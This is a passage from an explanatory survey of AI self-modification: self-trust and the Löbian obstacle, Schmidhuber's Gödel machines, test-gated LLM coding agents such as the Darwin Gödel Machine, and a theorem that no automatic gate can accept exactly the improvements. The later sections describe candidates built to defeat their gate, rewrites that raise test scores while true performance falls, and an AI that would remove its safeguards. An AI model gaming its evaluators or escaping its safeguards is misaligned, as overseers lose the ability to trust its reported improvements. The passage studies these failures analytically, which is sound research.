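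The theorem with exploration holds for any table, so it appears to cover the buttons. But its learning agent finds the best pair in the table and carries out both halves, as UDT 1.1 does. Elsewhere the paper describes the same agent as following UDT 1.0's rule, which can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent chooses each press separately, has settled on red, and almost always explores one press at a time. When it tries green, its other press is almost always red, so it gets nothing. It therefore stays with red at about $5 a round, although rewiring itself to press green twice would pay $10. The theorem's agent avoids this coordination problem only because it makes both choices together.

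The paper's results are also limited to changing one choice within a single system of estimates. A successor with its own logical inductor would have its own prices, and the paper leaves open how the parent should evaluate such a successor.

Demski has addressed a different simplification, which treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects are certain. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considers it an incremental improvement. The paper grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of UDT might communicate with each other, according to Demski's writing notes (2025).

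### Whether a fixed level would be enough

Some researchers doubt that self-trust of this kind is the right problem to work on. In an exchange with Demski, one proposed keeping some level of the system fixed, such as the learning algorithm, while what it learns becomes very powerful. No version of the system would then have to approve a replacement for that level, so the Löbian obstacle would not arise there. The researcher accepted that the obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself without limit, but expected useful guarantees to be easier to prove for a system with a fixed level.

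Demski agrees with part of this. He has lost interest in the logical approach to the obstacle because he thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and rely on less suspicious techniques. He would also rather establish safety properties of a whole system than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe.

He thinks self-trust matters even when the algorithm is fixed. If nobody understands what the algorithm has learned, it may contain agents with their own views on self-improvement. He doesn't think theorems about what the algorithm eventually converges to would help, because any interesting system takes too long to converge. The other researcher replied that a good guarantee for the whole system would already imply that such inner agents could not start improving themselves. Neither could point to a guarantee that strong, so they disagree partly about which unproved theorem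 would be easier to prove.

Demski argues more broadly that an AI that would remove its safeguards if it could is already in conflict with its designers, even if they never intend to let it. Keeping one level fixed limits how the system can modify itself, but does not determine what it would do if the restriction failed. This is a reason to study what agents prefer to change, though the theorems so far establish the right preferences only for agents that already know a great deal about their own choices. Demski's 2026 research description for the training programme MATS, titled *Abram Demski*, still lists "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

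He does expect reasoning like Löb's to remain useful for cooperation between agents, and hopes to base it on a result by James Payor. Payor's lemma states that if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. The proof is short:

1. T proves φ → (□φ → φ), because anything implies a true statement.
2. By D1 and D2, T proves □φ → □(□φ → φ).
3. With the assumption, this gives □φ → φ.
4. By D1, T proves □(□φ → φ), and the assumption then gives φ.

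The proof needs neither a self-referential sentence nor D3, the condition at which Löb's argument breaks down for probabilities.

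## Self-modification gated by proof or by testing: Gödel machines and the limits of automatic checks

A designer who cannot establish what an agent would prefer to change can still require each proposed rewrite to pass a check, or gate, before it takes effect. The gate can require a proof that the rewrite is an improvement, or it can run the new version on a set of tests. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, uses proofs. Several recent systems built on language models keep its name but use tests instead.

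### What a Gödel machine contains

Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer with a single life, divided into time steps. Its initial software has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, which deals with the environment and may be far from optimal. The other is a proof searcher. The software also contains axioms that describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the memory;
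- what the memory contains at the start, including the software itself;
- what the machine may assume about its environment;
- the rewards, the costs and the utility function, which is normally the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life;
- arithmetic and probability theory.

The software can include its own description by quining.

The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, most of which add an axiom or apply a rule of inference, so no invalid step can get in. One instruction turns the current contents of part of the memory into a theorem, which lets the machine use what it has observed. Along with the proof, the program writes a piece of code called switchprog. The proof has to end in a target theorem, which states that, at some time t,

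utility of running switchprog > utility of carrying on as before.

The time t lies slightly in the future because checking takes time. If the machine finds such a proof early enough, it waits until t, then transfers control to switchprog. This code may rewrite all the software, including the searcher and the rule for accepting rewrites. The only parts it cannot change are a few that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the inputs.

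The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time in proportion to a probability fixed in advance, with short programs getting the most. If a program with probability P would find a proof in a certain time, the searcher needs at most roughly 1/P times as long. With 32 equally likely instructions, a program of 20 instructions has probability 1/32²⁰, so the search could take up to about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can replace its searcher with a faster one if it proves that the change is worthwhile, but it first has to find that proof with the original searcher.

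### The claim of global optimality

Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine cannot get stuck with a small improvement and miss a larger one, as a program that accepts any improvement might. The machine compares each rewrite with carrying on as before, which includes continuing to search. Suppose switchprog A is worth 10, but another hour of searching would subtract 1 and lead the machine to adopt B, which is worth 15. Waiting is then worth 14, so the target theorem for A is false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. According to the global optimality theorem, any rewrite that the machine carries out is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

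The result is narrower than its name suggests. It compares the rewrite only with what this particular searcher would go on to find, which leaves out excellent programs the searcher would never reach. It also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove.

The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent. A consistent theory can still prove false statements, and a false target theorem could lead to a harmful rewrite, so the argument needs axioms that prove only true target theorems.

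### Comparing a rewrite with the machine's own future

The rule "switch if the new program is better" compares the new program with the present one, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's criterion compares it with a harmless default. Suppose that in the register example the present program is about to write 3 and 5, for a payoff of −1000. A new program that writes the correct pair with probability 1 per cent, and otherwise a wrong one, has an expected payoff of −989.8. The rule allows the switch because this is better than −1000, although leaving the registers alone would give a payoff of 0.

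Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's coin example raises a different problem for rules based on expected utility, because a suggester could see the coin before choosing what to propose. Schmidhuber's definition handles this by conditioning the utilities in the target theorem on the machine's whole state, including anything the searcher has seen. A proof must therefore account for everything in memory that bears on the outcome.

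Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as a suggester and verifier whose fallback is to remain a suggester and verifier. It therefore faces the Löbian obstacle if it considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine that uses the same theory.

Carrying on with the current program causes trouble too, even if the new program never proves anything. To prove that switching is better, the machine must set an upper limit on the value of carrying on. But it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case its later self could find a proof in favour of any action and might happen to choose the best one possible. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback.

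This conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose that the reward for writing a correct pair at step t is 20/t. Writing 2 and 6 now gets that reward, and no later action can get more than 20/(t + 1). The machine can therefore prove by arithmetic that writing now is better than waiting, without relying on its later proofs. But this argument works only for a program that is close to the best possible. At step 100, waiting could get at most 20/101, or about 0.198. A program guaranteed to get 90 per cent of the current maximum would get only 0.18, so the machine could not justify switching to it in this way.

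Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the searcher. Such a rewrite takes almost no time compared with the machine's life, but a faster searcher is an advantage only if its conclusions are good. If the theory were inconsistent, the faster searcher might find a proof in favour of writing 3 and 5 that the slower one would not have reached within the machine's life. Proving that the speed-up is worthwhile therefore seems to require trust in the theory, which the machine lacks.

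### Tests in place of proofs

The missing trust is only part of the difficulty for modern AI agents. Whether an extra tool helps a coding agent depends on how the underlying language model uses it, and nobody can derive that from axioms. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, so they test the changes instead.

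An earlier system, Gödel Agent, has no fixed gate of either kind. In *Gödel Agent* (2025), Yin, Wang and colleagues let a language model change the agent's own logic, guided only by high-level objectives in a prompt. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the agent does this by monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program while it runs. It can also edit the procedure that makes the edits, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes. Yin and colleagues report that it outperformed hand-designed agents in several domains.

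The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, a simple Python program that gives a language model a command line and a file editor. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to produce a new agent. The system favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

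The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a gate that accepted only immediate improvements would have cut off that lineage. Only the agents' code can change. The language model and the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents stay fixed.

In May 2025, after 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems from real software projects, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and another with no archive. Both did worse, which is evidence that self-modification and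 the archive each contributed.

The improvements also carried over to another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first agent scored 19.0 per cent and the best one 59.5 per cent. But the first agent was deliberately basic, so part of the gain came from adding features that other coding agents probably already had, such as editing a few lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file.

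The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that better coding agents are also better at improving themselves, since self-modification is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing agents' scores with the best results their descendants achieved. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation for the Darwin Gödel Machine was only 0.285.

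Their own system, first released in October 2025, rates an agent by the results of its clade (the agent and all its descendants). Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests and its two children pass 2 and 3. Agent B passes only 4, but its children pass 6 and 5. A has the higher individual score, but B's clade has passed half its tests and A's only a third, so the system is more likely to choose B to produce the next modification. With some precautions against counting the same results twice, this measure correlated at 0.778 with the descendants' best results.

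| | Gödel machine | Gödel Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | All software | The agent's code, including the procedure for changing it | The coding agent's code | The coding agent's code and prompts |
| What stays fixed | Hardware | The language model and the stated objective | The language model and the search method | The language model and the search method |
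| How it accepts a change | Proof that switching is better than continuing | The language model's judgement | The new agent runs and can still edit code | It keeps new agents and builds on those with successful clades |
| Reported result | Theorem only (2003) | Better than hand-designed agents in several domains (July 2025) | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified tasks (May 2025) | 53.2% to 61.4% on all of SWE-bench Verified (first released October 2025) |

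With the same starting agent and language models, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7 per cent) and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32 (53.3 per cent). The saving in computing time is more convincing, at 517 processor hours against 1,231. Wang and colleagues also claim that their system designs coding agents at a human level. On the 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that were not also used for the search, their agent scored 48.8 per cent and the best human-designed agent 48.3 per cent, a difference of one task. These two agents used different language models, but another comparison with the same model also differed by one task.

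Wang and colleagues prove that if we knew the true expected value of the best agent that each clade would eventually produce, we could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters. A machine with a single life, whose mistakes count and whose proof search takes time, satisfies none of these assumptions. Their system also only estimates the true value from past test results, and the theorem does not cover decisions based on estimates.

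Newer systems have much higher reported scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced another descendant. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues scored 78.3 per cent on the 60 tasks and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, apparently with this system. They used a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the scores alone do not show how much of the increase came from a better method of self-modification.

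### A candidate that defeats its gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026), Brian Moser and colleagues ask whether any automatic gate could accept every improvement and nothing else. They assume the gate is a program that takes the current program p and a candidate q, and always halts with a verdict. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

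The register example shows why no gate can be both. Let p be a program that leaves the registers alone, for a payoff of 0. By the recursion theorem, we can write a candidate q that has access to its own text and does the following:

- it runs the gate on p and q;
- if the verdict is "accept", it writes 3 and 5;
- if the verdict is "reject", it writes 2 and 6.

The gate always either accepts or rejects q. If it accepts q, then q writes a wrong pair, so the gate has accepted a program worth −1000. If it rejects q, then q would write the correct pair, so the gate has rejected an improvement worth 20.

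Moser and colleagues use a simpler score, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some behaviour scores higher than another. They acknowledge that this first theorem is close to Rice's theorem, but their proof adds an explicit candidate that uses the gate's own code to defeat the gate. They regard this as the formal counterpart of an AI system that learns to exploit its evaluator.

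### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

Moser and colleagues show that the gate's task is also impossible if it only has to find one improvement instead of judging every candidate. Such a searcher would read the code of a proposal generator, return an improvement whenever the generator's list contains one, and report failure otherwise. Rice's theorem does not directly cover this task.

Their generator proposes a candidate q first and then only copies of p. The candidate runs the searcher on this generator, which the recursion theorem allows. If the searcher returns q, q behaves badly, so the searcher has returned a program that is not an improvement. If the searcher returns anything else or reports failure, q behaves well, so the searcher has missed an improvement that the generator proposed.

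Letting the gate toss coins does not avoid this limit. Suppose such a gate always stops, and its verdict on every pair of programs is right with probability at least 2/3. Because it always stops, it can toss only a limited number of coins for any given pair. A deterministic program can therefore try every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least 1/2. That program would be a gate that is always right, which the first theorem rules out.

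We can also hide the gate from the proposer. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. A proposer that cannot read the gate's code cannot follow the recipe for q, but q still exists, so the gate is still not right about every program. Giving the gate a memory doesn't fix this, because for each state of its memory there is a candidate that defeats it in that state. The proposer may also learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts.

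Splitting the work among several AI agents does not avoid the problem either. If one agent proposes changes and another reviews them, a single program can simulate both. The theorem then applies as long as replacing the proposer can change whether the result is good or bad.

### Tests with a time limit

The proofs depend on behaviour that no test can check in a fixed time. Suppose that we give each program at most T steps, count only the answers it produces within them, and limit both the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. A searcher can then run every proposal and return the first with a higher test score than the present program. It returns only programs that raise the test score, and if it has time to generate all the proposals, it finds one whenever the proposals include one.

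The candidate q no longer works, because it has to run the searcher before it can answer. The searcher runs q for up to T steps, so q cannot finish running the searcher within T steps. The candidate therefore scores 0 on the test, and the searcher does not select it.

These guarantees cover only the test score. Moser and colleagues give an example in which the test score rises at every rewrite while the true score falls. The table shows this example for six tasks. The true score also counts correct answers that arrive after the time limit.

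| Program | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First rewrite | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second rewrite | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third rewrite | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each rewrite speeds up one late answer and makes another late answer wrong. The searcher accepts all three, although none of the programs refers to itself or tries to deceive the searcher. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

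In this example, the true score can never fall below the test score, because every answer that passes the test also counts towards the true score. Real tests do not guarantee this, because a coding agent can pass every test with a change that damages something the tests do not cover, and the damage may be far larger than the gain. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-improvement could make misalignment worse over successive generations.

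A time limit on the tests also does not always make scores easy to compare. If an agent interacts with a random environment, its score is an expected reward. Moser and colleagues show how to calculate this score exactly when the number of steps, actions and observations is finite, all the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions, and the agent has limited computing time at each step. If the probabilities and rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, no program can always decide whether one score is higher than another. The gate can still accept a candidate when an approximation shows that it is better by a clear margin.

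### How far the theorem reaches

The impossibility applies only to gates that must be both sound and complete. Either property is possible alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A gate that requires a proof, as the Gödel machine does, is sound if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many improvements.

By going through all possible proofs, a program can list every pair p, q that such a gate could accept. No program can list every pair in which q is an improvement. If one could, then fixing q as a program that outputs 1 would give a list of all the programs that do not output 1, including those that run forever, and no program can produce that list. The gate must therefore miss some improvements. If it missed only finitely many, adding them to its list would make the list complete, so it misses infinitely many.

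This is compatible with Fallenstein and Soares' criticism of the Gödel machine. Moser and colleagues assume from the outside that the axioms are true, whereas Fallenstein and Soares ask what the machine can prove for itself. A Gödel machine with true axioms never makes a rewrite that is worse than continuing without it, but it may be able to justify very few rewrites.

A cautious gate loses nothing by rejecting the candidate q, because q would have written 3 and 5 if that gate had accepted it. Only a different gate could have obtained the 20 by accepting q. The infinitely many improvements that a proof-based gate misses are a more serious loss, because they need not depend on the gate.

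A gate can also be both sound and complete for a restricted class of programs. For example, if each candidate must write one fixed pair and stop, the gate only has to add and multiply. Generating candidates without any information about the gate also blocks the construction of q, but it prevents the proposer from learning from past verdicts and does not make an arbitrary program's behaviour any easier to determine.

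The theorem covers only gates that are programs, so it does not apply to a gate that consults a person. It therefore does not rule out human oversight, but it also does not show that people would judge the candidates correctly.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often a real proposer would produce a candidate that defeats its gate. Mistakes also vary in how much harm they do. The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts almost any agent that still works, so it often accepts agents worse than their parents. Its agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits, and the archive keeps earlier versions, so a bad rewrite mostly wastes computing time. A gate for an agent that acts in the world cannot be as permissive, because restoring the old code does not undo what the new code has done.
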